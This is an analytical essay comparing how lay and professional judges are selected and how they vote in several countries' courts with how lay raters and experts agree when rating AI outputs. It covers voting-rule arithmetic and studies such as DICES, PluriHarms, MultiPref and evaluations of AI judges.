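German parties also propose many of the candidates for lay judge. According to Hans and colleagues, courts there tend to reappoint people whose background and attitude resemble a judge's, which helps explain why German lay judges have so much in common with the professionals. This practice may also make lay judges less likely to disagree with the professionals.

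English lay magistrates volunteer, and nothing in that process ensures a balance of age, class or politics. Volunteers need spare time and the confidence to judge others. Several attempts to recruit beyond the white, middle-aged middle class have not made magistrates representative. Sweden partly shares this problem, because its lay judges also have to put themselves forward.

Drawing names at random, as American courts do for juries, comes closest to a cross-section of the public in age, class and political opinion. It still misses people who are not registered to vote, whose address is out of date or who ignore the summons. Most American courts also exclude people with a serious criminal record. Lawyers can then remove some of the remaining candidates without giving a reason, and in capital cases they remove black candidates 2.5 times as often as white ones.

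Verdicts would still depend on who serves even if lay people were chosen perfectly at random. Random selection prevents anyone from steering the choice, but some panels will still differ greatly from others by chance. In two earlier studies of serious criminal trials in Florida, Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson found that verdicts varied with the race and age of the people who happened to be in the jury pool that day.

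### Do raters' backgrounds predict their safety ratings?

AI developers also have to choose their lay people. In 2023, the DICES dataset recorded how raters in the United States and India judged the safety of a chatbot's replies in 990 conversations, so that researchers could study disagreement between groups. That chatbot is now long out of date, but *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) includes DICES in a much broader analysis of eight datasets. These cover chatbot conversations, AI-generated images, and offensive or hateful text. They were the only datasets the three researchers found that recorded both where raters came from and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

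Saakyan and colleagues started with a statistical model in which a rating depends on the item and on how strict the rater is. They then added the raters' age, gender and, where known, ethnicity. This improved the model's fit in six of the eight datasets, but reduced the unexplained differences between raters by only about 5% on average. They also tried adding the part of the world whose values the rater was likely to share, based on an international survey. This too improved the fit in six datasets and explained about 5% of the differences. Background therefore helps predict ratings, but most of the difference in strictness between raters has other causes.

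Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, reached a similar result with a different method. They had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system on a scale from 0 to 100, and deliberately included many borderline requests. The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. The study has only 100 raters and covers requests, not the AI system's answers, so differences between particular groups need checking in other studies.

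A small average effect can hide large differences on particular items, as it did in Gothenburg, where Sweden Democrats had no overall effect on convictions. Saakyan and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the items in their datasets are culturally sensitive, meaning that raters overall would probably call them safe but people from one cultural group would call them unsafe. *PluriHarms* found that some traits mattered more for certain subjects, such as harm to children, though these effects were small. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that Black raters of AI-generated images agreed more closely than other raters with assessments based on the safety policy when the issue was bias.

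An unbalanced choice of lay people may do more harm in AI than in court, although this is an inference. An unusual bench in Gothenburg affects only the cases it hears, and the next defendant gets a different bench. A developer who combines thousands of ratings largely removes the effect of drawing a few unusual raters, but not a bias in the whole pool. If nine-tenths of raters come from groups that find a certain insult harmless, more ratings from the same pool will only make the developer more certain that it is harmless.

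Developers could look for such items with Gothenburg's method, by assigning raters to answers at random, recording the raters' backgrounds, and checking whether particular groups change the result for some kinds of answers. Saakyan and colleagues found that AI models are not reliable substitutes for raters from different cultures, but can help identify items those raters are likely to disagree on. A developer could then pay for a wider range of human raters only for those items.

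## Which voting and speaking rules let both groups count?

How much lay judges can achieve depends on the court's rules as well as on who they are. In Sweden and in Germany's lower criminal courts, they can convict a defendant over the professional judge's objection. In Japan and Taiwan, a conviction needs votes from both lay and professional judges. Giving lay judges equal votes makes verdicts more accurate when they are almost as good as the professional at deciding the question, and less accurate when they are much worse. Courts also have rules about who speaks first and who explains the decision, but there is far less evidence on whether these help.

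### Who can convict, and who can prevent it

Germany requires a two-thirds majority for any decision against the accused on guilt or punishment. According to the official leaflet for lay judges, the Landesjustizverwaltungen's *Merkblatt für Schöffen*, a conviction takes two votes on a bench of three, three on a bench of four, or four on a bench of five.

| Court | Professionals and lay members | Votes needed to convict | Can lay members convict alone? | Who can block a conviction alone? |
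|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, lower court | 1 + 2 | 2 of 3 | Yes, if both agree | Both lay judges |
| Germany, enlarged lower court | 2 + 2 | 3 of 4 | No | Both lay judges, or both professionals |
| Germany, higher court | 3 + 2 | 4 of 5 | No | Both lay judges, or any two professionals |
| Sweden | 1 + 3 | 3 of 4 | Yes, if all three agree | Any two lay judges |
| Japan, usual bench | 3 + 6 | 5 of 9, from both groups | No | Any five lay members, or all three professionals |
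| Japan, small bench | 1 + 4 | 3 of 5, from both groups | No | Any three lay members, or the professional |
| Taiwan | 3 + 6 | 6 of 9, from both groups | No | Any four lay members, or all three professionals |
| Belgium, assize court | 3 + 12 jurors | 8 jurors, or 7 jurors and 2 judges | Yes, if eight agree | Any six jurors |
| South Korea | Judges beside 5, 7 or 9 jurors | The judges decide | No | The judges |

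German lay judges have less power in more serious cases. Rönnau points out in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System* that the two lay judges on a lower bench can overrule the one professional, but when two sit with three professionals, they can only block a conviction. From 1924, German courts for the most serious crimes had six lay judges and three professionals, until a 1975 reform cut the lay judges to two. Under today's two-thirds rule, those six could have convicted without any professional's vote.

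Japan also seats six lay judges with three professionals. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Overview of the Saiban-in (Lay Judge) System*, a majority for guilt must include at least one professional, or the accused is acquitted. But five lay judges who doubt the accused's guilt can prevent a conviction even if all three professionals are convinced of it.

The *Act on Criminal Trials with the Participation of Saiban-in* (Japanese Law Translation, 2004) also allows a bench of one professional and four lay members when nobody disputes the charged facts and neither side objects. The professional can veto any conviction, although the veto should rarely matter in such cases.

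Taiwan has used benches of three professional judges and six citizens since 2023. Its Citizen Judges Act, printed in the presidential gazette 總統府公報 in 2020, requires six of the nine to vote for guilt, including at least one from each group. Four doubtful citizens can block a conviction, one fewer than in Japan.

In Belgium, the professional judges vote on guilt only when the jury is closely divided. If the jurors convict seven to five, the three judges also vote, and the conviction stands only if at least two of them agree with the majority. South Korea gives its judges the most power, since they may convict or acquit against the jury's advice. It is the only one of these countries where professionals can convict without any lay support.

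A professional veto may suit people who distrust lay judges. Pivaty, Hübner and colleagues (2025), in *Lay justice in Western Europe*, interviewed 17 citizens of the Netherlands, where courts have almost no lay judges. Mixed panels had the most support among the ways for citizens to take part in decisions, because a professional is present, and some interviewees wanted the professional to keep the deciding vote. Seventeen interviews are too few to show what the Dutch public thinks, but the interviewees' worry that citizens are too emotional is common.

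### When do equal votes make a verdict more accurate?

Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict 80% of the time and each of two lay judges does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent and that the majority decides. The bench is right if the judge is right and at least one lay judge agrees, or if both lay judges are right and the judge is wrong:

0.8 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.728 + 0.098 = 82.6%

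Two people who are each less accurate than the judge have improved on the judge. But if the judge is right 90% of the time and the lay judges 60%, the result is

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 79.2%

and the court would do much better to let the judge decide alone.

Lay votes change the result only when both lay judges oppose the professional. In the first example, they overrule a mistaken professional in 9.8% of all cases and a correct one in 7.2%. In the second, the figures are 3.6% and 14.4%.

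More generally, if the judge is right with probability p and each lay judge with probability q, the majority does better than the judge alone when

(1 − p)q² > p(1 − q)²

Lay judges who are right 70% of the time improve on any professional judge who is right less than about 84% of the time, but if the lay judges are right only 60% of the time, that threshold falls to about 69%.

Rearranging the inequality and taking logarithms gives

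2 ln(q / (1 − q)) > ln(p / (1 − p))

A member's vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), called the log-odds, where p is the probability that the member is right. The court adds up the weights on each side, and the side with the larger total wins. This works because each independent vote multiplies the odds that a verdict is right, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. No other way of combining independent votes is right more often, provided that guilt and innocence are equally likely at the outset and each member is equally good at recognising both.

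A professional judge who is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 1.39, and a lay judge who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. Two lay judges who agree have a combined weight of 1.69, so they should be able to outvote the professional. If the professional is right 90% of the time and each lay judge 60%, the weights are 2.20 and 0.41, and six lay judges would have to agree to outvote the professional. Someone who guesses at random gets a weight of zero.

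| Bench | Accuracy of each professional and lay member | Professionals alone | Equal votes | Log-odds weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 80% and 70% | 80.0% | 82.6% | 82.6% |
| 1 + 2 | 90% and 60% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 90.0% |
| 3 + 6 | 80% and 70% | 89.6% | 93.8% | 94.1% |
| 3 + 6 | 90% and 60% | 97.2% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

The rows for nine members assume a simple majority and don't require both groups to agree. When the two groups are close in ability, equal votes do almost as well as the best possible weights and are much easier to defend in public. When the groups differ widely in ability, equal votes do six to eleven percentage points worse than the best weights.

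These accuracy figures are all invented, but a gap as wide as 90% to 60% seems more plausible for a point of law than for whether a witness lied. Japan and Taiwan divide the work accordingly. Their professional judges alone interpret the law and rule on procedure, and the whole bench decides what happened, how the law applies to it and what the punishment should be. German lay judges also vote on how to interpret the law, where the case for counting their votes equally is weakest by this calculation.

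### Deference, shared errors and the cost of a wrongful conviction

If both lay judges adopt the professional's opinion, all three votes reflect one person's view, and the bench's accuracy in the first example falls from 82.6% back to 80%. Even one deferential lay judge has this effect, because that judge and the professional always form a majority.

Deference can also help. If the professional is right 90% of the time and each lay judge 60%, always following the professional would raise the bench's accuracy from 79.2% to 90%. But lay judges may defer on every question, including those where they know as much as the professional.

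The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that the members' mistakes are independent, since everyone on the bench hears the same evidence and then discusses it. Suppose the two lay judges in the first example always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they come from similar backgrounds. They then outvote the professional judge whenever they disagree, and the bench is right only 70% of the time. Because their votes always coincide, the two should together count as one vote.

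A simple majority also treats a wrongful conviction as no worse than a wrongful acquittal. That can justify a rule like Japan's, even where lay judges are good enough to deserve equal votes. Suppose 85% of defendants are guilty and a court should convict only if it is at least 90% certain. If both lay judges in the first example favour conviction and the professional favours acquittal, the odds of guilt are

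(0.85 / 0.15) × (0.7 / 0.3)² × (0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 7.7 to 1

or about 89%, which is not quite enough. If the professional and one lay judge favour conviction and the other lay judge does not, the probability is about 96%. If only the professional favours conviction, it is about 81%. The best rule in this example is to convict only when the professional and at least one lay judge agree.

This is not a strong argument for the Japanese rule, however. If 88% of defendants were guilty instead of 85%, the two lay judges' votes would be enough to convict. Courts don't know this percentage or how accurate their members are, so they cannot calculate the best rule.

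### Punishment and other questions of value

The calculation does not apply to questions of value, because no answer to them is simply correct. For example, nobody can be right 70% of the time about whether a burglar deserves ten months in prison or twelve. A court can still ask whether a sentence is lawful or similar to earlier ones, but that is separate from what the burglar deserves. How much each vote should count on questions of value depends on whose values ought to shape the punishment, and a professional's better record on facts doesn't settle that.

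The same reasoning may apply to AI, though this is an inference. If it does, developers could weight the judgments of lay raters and expert reviewers on factual questions by testing how accurately each group answers questions with known answers. They could not use this method to set weights for questions such as whether a joke is too cruel, because there is no known right answer to test against.

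Courts have to settle on one sentence even when every member proposes a different one. In Germany, the bench starts with the harshest proposal and adds its votes to those for the next harshest, continuing until a proposal has two-thirds of the votes. The leaflet gives the example of a five-member court in which two members want a year in prison, two want eight months and one wants six. The two votes for a year count towards eight months, which then has the four votes it needs. If three members want six months and two want four, the sentence is four months, because three votes out of five are less than two-thirds.

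On a bench of three, this method always selects the middle proposal. If the professional proposes a sentence between those of the two lay judges, the professional gets that sentence without persuading anyone. A judge who usually gets the sentence they proposed therefore doesn't necessarily dominate the bench.

Japan and Taiwan count in a similar way for most sentences, but the total must be a majority that includes both groups. Until it is, votes for a harsher sentence are added to those for the next harshest. Suppose all six lay members want ten years and all three professionals want seven. The votes for ten years include no professional, so they count towards seven years, which becomes the sentence. The result is the same if the professionals want ten years and the lay members want seven. Whenever each group is unanimous but the two disagree, the milder sentence prevails. A death sentence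 in Taiwan needs six of the nine votes rather than five, again including both groups.

### Who speaks first

A professional judge's opinion can influence lay judges only if they hear it before forming their own. Germany's Courts Constitution Act, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's translation, therefore has lay judges vote before professionals, the younger before the older, and the presiding judge last. But Rönnau explains that on a bench with only one professional, that judge first proposes a decision, then the lay judges vote, and the judge votes last. The lay judges already know what the judge wants when they vote, so voting first gives them little protection. The rule matters even less when the members talk until they seem to agree and never vote formally.

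In Sweden, the professional judge gives an opinion first and the lay judges last. Pivaty and colleagues studied three countries in depth and found that lay people contributed least in Sweden and most in England. In the other two systems, the Belgian jury and the English lay magistrates, lay people can decide on guilt without a professional's vote, so the comparison can't show that speaking order caused the difference. It also relied on existing literature and only two to five interviews per country. Lay people thought they contributed more than professional judges acknowledged, and the Gothenburg study shows that Swedish lay judges can change verdicts.

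Japanese law does not fix a speaking order. It requires lay members to state an opinion, and it requires the presiding judge to explain the law considerately and give the lay members enough opportunity to speak. A talkative judge could meet these duties and still dominate the discussion.

Taiwan's rules are stricter. Citizens must state their opinions on the facts, the law and the sentence before the professionals do. Losing the vote on guilt does not excuse them from giving an opinion on the sentence, and a citizen who refuses to give an opinion without good reason risks a fine of up to 30,000 Taiwan dollars. But the presiding judge speaks first, explaining the legal principles, the disputed issues and what the evidence showed. The judge can influence the citizens at this stage without stating an opinion, for example by describing an alibi as "the defendant's story".

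*Lay Participation in Taiwan*, a study based on observation of four mock trials and interviews with the lay participants, identified professionals' domination of deliberations as one of three main problems. It recommends training for both lay judges and legal professionals. Four mock trials are enough to reveal the problem but not to show whether a different speaking order would solve it.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by showing many mock benches the same recorded trial, having the judge speak first in half of them and last in the others, and comparing how often lay members kept their initial opinions. Until someone has done this with mixed benches, letting lay judges speak first is a plausible safeguard that takes almost no effort. Pivaty and colleagues doubt more generally that the legal guarantees of equality for lay judges work in practice.

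### Separate discussion and advisory verdicts

Lay judges could also talk among themselves before the professionals join them. This might matter a good deal on the common German bench, where the two lay judges have almost no chance of prevailing unless they agree from the start. At present, they may not find out in time that they agree. However, talking first could lead them to reinforce each other's mistakes and enter the joint discussion as a block.

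Separate lay discussion in mixed tribunals remains a proposal. Taiwanese law rules it out in the final deliberation, where citizens and professionals must both be present throughout. In Japan, only the professionals meet separately. They decide questions of law and procedure among themselves and may let the lay members listen and comment.

South Korea's advisory jury comes closest to separate discussion in practice, since it deliberates largely without the judge. A judge who departs from its verdict must explain why to the defendant in court and again in the written judgment. This makes it harder to ignore the jury without a good reason, and may be one cause of the high Korean agreement rate. But there is no comparison group of judges who could depart from the verdict without explaining, so we can't tell from the agreement rate how much the duty to explain matters.

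Korean jurors can form an opinion separately from the judges, but it does not bind the court. Lay judges on a German lower bench have enough votes to impose their view, though they rarely get the chance to form it separately. A court could combine the two arrangements by having lay members discuss the case first, record their opinions and then vote with the professionals.

### Reasons and lists of questions

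A bench that must give reasons has to connect its decision to the evidence, and a higher court can then find mistakes. The duty also gives power to whoever writes the reasons. In Germany, professional judges who are outvoted can draft the judgment badly or warn the lay judges of an appeal.

Taiwan's professional judges also write and sign the judgment, but other rules weaken this advantage. When the bench convicts, they need only list the evidence and explain the decision on the important disputed points. An appeal court may overturn the findings of fact only if they conflict with logic or common experience in a way that clearly affected the result. The threat of an appeal should therefore carry less weight during deliberation, though this is an inference from the wording of the law, not a finding from a study of deliberations.

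In Taiwan, the parties may also read the opinions from the deliberation once the judgment is final, but they may not copy them, and the court removes the citizens' personal details. Japan forbids anyone to reveal individual opinions or even how many members held each view. Letting the parties read the opinions could discourage professional judges from dismissing citizens' views, because the defence might later notice. It could also make citizens more cautious about what they say.

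Written questions can also give structure to a lay decision, as in Belgium, where jurors answer them about the charges. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons but that the accused must be able to understand the verdict. The jury had answered 32 questions, but only four concerned Taxquet, and those four did not mention the specific circumstances of the case. Belgium had changed its law by the time of the ruling, and its assize courts now state the main reasons for a verdict.

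Lists can help lay judges by stopping a discussion from jumping straight to the professional's conclusion. But a vote on each question can produce a different result from a vote on the verdict. Suppose a man stands trial for assault and claims self-defence:

| | Did he hit the victim? | Can the court rule out self-defence? | Is he guilty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
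| First lay judge | Yes | No | No |
| Second lay judge | No | Yes | No |

Both questions get two votes for "yes", so a bench that votes only on the questions convicts, as the professional wants, even though both lay judges oppose conviction. If the bench voted on the verdict instead, it would acquit by two to one. A court can avoid this conflict by using the questions to organise the discussion and then voting on guilt as a whole.

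These rules on reasons and questions are law in several countries, but the case for them rests on legal argument. It would take experiments to show whether they increase lay judges' influence in mixed tribunals.

### Taiwan's results so far

Early figures from Taiwan measure participation more than influence. *The judicial practice of citizen judge system* (2023) reports that around 53% of citizens called for selection attended, and concludes that most people are willing to take part. That conclusion is too strong, because attendance is a legal duty and people who stay away without good reason risk a fine. If those who attend differ from those who don't, the benches will also be less representative than the random draw suggests.

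In surveys by the Judicial Yuan, which runs Taiwan's courts, most citizen judges said they trusted the judiciary significantly more after serving and would serve again, according to Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. This is encouraging, but a citizen who agreed with the professionals about everything could give the same answers as one who changed the professionals' minds.

Taiwan's law provides for a six-year evaluation from 2023, with annual reports and its own research staff. Citizens give their opinions before the professionals do, and the courts keep a record of these opinions, so Taiwan may have evidence that other countries lack of what lay judges thought before hearing the professionals' opinions. If the evaluators could use anonymized records, they could count how often citizens first disagreed with the professionals and how often the bench then adopted the citizens'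 view.

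## How often do lay raters and experts agree about AI output?

When two lay raters agree with each other on which AI answer is better, and two experts do too, the two pairs still disagree about a quarter of the time. Lay people and experts can agree much more often on a narrow yes-or-no question. Experts also often disagree with each other, so a lay rater who disagrees with one expert may agree with another.

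### The same answers, rated by both groups

Most preference data can't show how often lay raters and experts agree, because different people rated different answers or the developer published only average scores. MultiPref, which Miranda and colleagues released in 2024, is an exception. Two lay raters and two experts judged each of its 10,461 comparisons between answers from six AI models. Each rater chose the first answer, the second answer, or a tie.

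MultiPref was built on the assumption that people within a group would not vary. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this and found that the two experts gave different labels in 50.1% of comparisons. When two experts disagree, there is no majority, so the label assigned to "the experts" depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. To avoid such rules, Jha concentrated on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) in which the lay raters agreed with each other and the experts agreed with each other.

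| Lay pair and expert pair, each unanimous | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same label | 76.4% |
| One pair saw a tie, the other preferred an answer | 14.4% |
| Opposite winners | 9.2% |

Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, since the comparisons on which the members of each pair agree are probably the easier ones. Across the whole dataset, the share with opposite winners ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how splits are counted. The low figure counts every split as a tie, which divides the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 comparisons, so it isn't evidence of closer agreement.

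### How much of the gap comes from expertise?

Two lay raters and two experts may differ simply because any four people would. Suppose that lay people and experts have identical tastes, and that everyone picks the most popular label with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6. Two people then agree in

(2/3)² + 2 × (1/6)² = 1/2

of comparisons, just like MultiPref's experts. Two pairs are both unanimous in a quarter of comparisons, close to the actual 27.6%, and they are unanimous for the same label in (2/3)⁴ + 2 × (1/6)⁴ ≈ 19.9%. Among the comparisons where both pairs are unanimous, they therefore differ in

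1 − 0.199 / 0.25 ≈ 20%

This is not far below the 23.6% that Jha found, although expertise makes no difference in this example. If the most popular label is one of the two answers, the pairs name opposite winners about 10% of the time, slightly more than in MultiPref.

The example exaggerates the role of chance because it makes every comparison equally hard. Some real comparisons are obvious, and pairs of raters would be unanimous mostly on those, so two unanimous pairs would differ less often than in the example. Expertise therefore probably explains more than the remaining three or four percentage points, but these figures aren't enough to tell how much more. Having a second pair of lay raters judge each comparison would show how often two lay pairs differ.

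Jha's other dataset, MT-Bench, also suggests caution, because two groups of knowledgeable people differed there about as much as lay raters and experts did in MultiPref. The benchmark's builders and a group of recruited experts had judged the same answers. In the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, their labels differed 30.5% of the time and they named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

In court, judges and juries disagree mostly when the evidence is close. MultiPref shows no such pattern, as lay and expert labels differed in 48% of comparisons between models of similar quality and in 51% of comparisons between models far apart in quality. But these percentages include splits that a tie-breaking rule decided, which may hide a pattern. Even a much better model also sometimes writes the worse answer.

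### Why a ranking can hide the disagreement

Developers often use preference data to rank models by how often their answers win. The six models in MultiPref ranked in the same order whether Jha used the lay labels or the expert labels, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. For example, lay raters and experts might name opposite winners in 20 of 100 contests between models X and Y. If each group favours X in ten of those 20, X has the same number of wins under either set of labels.

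The cancellation in MultiPref was imperfect, and switching from expert to lay labels changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places if the lower one gains on the other by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' changes has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so models four points apart have about a 6% chance of swapping, and models one point apart about 35%. Swaps become more likely when more models share the same range of win rates, because the gaps between them shrink.

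| Models, evenly spaced | Gap between neighbours | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | over 99.9% |

The real models were unevenly spaced, with one 11.1 points from its neighbour and another pair only 0.8 points apart. Applying the same method to the actual gaps gives roughly a 60% chance of a change in ranking, so the stable ranking owed more to luck than the table suggests. Jha also obtained 28% by repeatedly resampling the real comparisons and treats the match with the table as support for the larger rankings. But the table assumes even gaps, so the match may be a coincidence. The standard deviation is also based on only six models. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a long ranking of closely matched models very likely depends on who did the rating.

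A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so disagreements between lay raters and experts can affect it even when the two groups' totals are equal. In the example of X and Y, 20 of the 100 training records would be reversed if the developer had hired the other group. Random reversals would mostly average out in a large dataset, but if lay raters tend to prefer confident answers and experts cautious ones, the reward model will learn whichever preference its raters had. Jha did not train any reward models, so the size of this effect is unknown.

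### A narrower question

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) found much closer agreement on German TikTok comments. Lay raters decided whether comments were hostile to immigrants, and an expert then labelled 120 of the same comments without seeing the lay raters' answers. The expert agreed with the lay majority on 88.3% of them, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.73.

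Here the expert and the lay raters disagreed mostly about comments that had also divided the lay raters, which accounted for 11 of the 14 disagreements. The expert agreed with the lay raters on 96.3% of the comments on which they were unanimous and on 71.8% of those on which they were split.

Unlike MultiPref, this task used comments written by people, not AI systems. The raters looked for one property in one short text, whereas someone comparing two chatbot answers has to weigh accuracy, tone, length and much else. There were only two possible labels, and the lay label usually came from three or six people rather than MultiPref's two.

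The guidelines also split the judgement into two questions. Raters first said whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, then whether it portrayed these groups negatively. A comment counted as hostile only if both answers were yes. This separated contempt for immigrants from criticism of a policy, which raters had confused in an earlier trial, where ten other lay raters answered a single question and reached a kappa of 0.175. With two questions, the average kappa between lay raters was 0.47.

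The new questions may not have caused all of that rise, because the raters changed too. Hakimi and colleagues also dropped one of their eight recruits for agreeing too little with the others, which raises agreement by itself. Only one expert took part, so the study can't show whether a second expert would have matched the lay majority as closely.

### When experts disagree with each other

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then separately scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as correctness, empathy and potential harm.

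The psychiatrists' agreement was poor on all eight qualities. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. It was lowest for whether a response made the limits of an AI system clear. On that quality, another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203. An alpha of 0 means agreement at chance level, so the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

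One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 for this quality, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another psychiatrist was satisfied if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical framework. One put avoiding harm first, another asked whether the response would lead the person to seek help, and the strictest gave most weight to the user's culture and circumstances, so an average of their scores does not represent any of these views.

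The low correlations may exaggerate the disagreement. The psychiatrists' average scores were 4.2, 3.8 and 3.6, and individual ratings typically lay about half a point from the average for that response. If most responses are similarly good, even small differences between raters outweigh the differences between responses and lower the correlation, much as kappa falls when nearly every defendant is guilty. Jafari and colleagues stress that psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide than about attention disorders, but the gap was only 0.14 points. They also contradict themselves about which end of the harm scales means more harm, so their claim that the strictest psychiatrist saw the most danger is doubtful.

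They think that longer training would not have helped, because somebody would have had to abandon a defensible view. This is probably right about whether a chatbot should have to remind users that it is an AI. But anyone can check whether a particular response contains such a reminder. A developer could split the question, much as Hakimi and colleagues split theirs, by asking raters only whether the reminder is there and deciding separately whether to require it.

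Experts don't always agree with their own earlier ratings. In Lin, Hirota and colleagues' *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), nine specialists in language technology and IT scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small.

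Lin and colleagues also asked the experts how they decided. When an AI model was given each expert's stated criteria along with its other information, it got worse at predicting the scores of seven of the nine experts. Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts may have partly rationalised their scores afterwards, though the model was small and dated from 2024, and a better one might have used the criteria well. The psychiatrists also explained their ratings only after finishing them, so their frameworks may be tidier than the judgements they made at the time.

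Doctors agree more often when they check an answer against a stated criterion. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 186 physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 such checks, nearly all of which had two raters. They disagreed in 19% of checks on whether an answer expressed the right amount of uncertainty and 30% of checks on whether it asked for missing information.

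Studies of legal AI show a similar range, though they compare lawyers only with each other and with AI judges. Three legal experts who scored 50 exam answers for *LEXam* (2025) reached an average kappa of 0.49. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), legal experts reached 0.61 on the risk that a simulated dispute would end in court, but only 0.34 on how satisfied the parties were. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed strongly after receiving a detailed list of the issues in each case. Across these fields, agreement seems to depend at least as much on the form of the question as on the raters' profession.

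### What experts notice and lay raters miss

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), experts agreed with each other much more than with lay raters, which makes the gap between the two groups harder to dismiss as ordinary variation between people. The study used 200 conversations in which one person tried to support another. Three communication experts had a median kappa of 0.58 with each other but only 0.33 with the crowd, which gave more generous ratings.

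In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied replies from GPT-5.6 to people who had described their troubles online. Two trained raters from a counselling programme and about three lay raters per reply looked for several behaviours, including endorsement, such as agreeing with a user that a friend had cancelled dinner out of spite. In the 30 cases where both trained raters found endorsement, a majority of the lay raters also found it in 18 (60%). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

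| Kappa between | Comforting the user | Endorsing the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Average lay and average trained rating | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Each of two AI judges and the average trained rating | 0.67 and 0.72 | 0.63 and 0.65 |

Averages vary less than individual ratings, so the second and third rows have an advantage over the first. Even the trained raters were unsure what counts as endorsement, and some of what the lay raters missed may have been a matter of opinion.

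Evidence from medicine is harder to interpret. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated three chatbots' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the lay raters liked all three about equally. Both groups may have been right, because the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

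The gap can also change when the AI system changes. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed readers pairs of short passages in the style of a famous author, one by a trained writer and one by an AI model. With ordinary prompting, readers with a graduate degree in creative writing strongly preferred the human prose, while general readers thought the AI's was better. The researchers then trained a model on each author's complete works, which removed many of its clichés. After that, both groups tended to prefer the AI passage for quality, with estimated probabilities of 58% for readers with the degree and 70% for general readers.

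In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which used a similar design, the measured gap between experts and lay people in judging quality fell from 38.7 to 6.7 percentage points after such training. An agreement rate from one generation of AI systems may therefore not hold for the next.

### Do AI judges side with the crowd?

Jha had three AI judges each rate 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, with the two answers shown in both orders. All three agreed more often with the lay majority than with the expert majority. The agreement rates below cover only the comparisons in which the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

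| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with lay raters | Choices that reversed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 24.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 23.7% |

The lean towards the crowd is small, and it shrinks to between two and four points when all comparisons are included. For two of the judges, that smaller lean could be due to chance. The order of the answers affected the results far more than whether the labels came from lay raters or experts.

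Jha suggests, but has not tested, that these models picked up lay preferences because developers trained them on preference data from lay raters. Alternatively, the expert labels may be noisier, which would make them harder for anyone to match. Jha had expected the most consistent judge to lean furthest toward lay raters, but it leaned least, and neither explanation obviously accounts for that.

An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a larger gap between GPT-4's agreement with lay people and its agreement with experts. When choosing the better of two answers about diet or mental health, GPT-4 agreed with lay people 80% of the time, with dietitians 64% and with psychologists 60%. Each field had only 25 questions, so the gap amounts to four or five questions.

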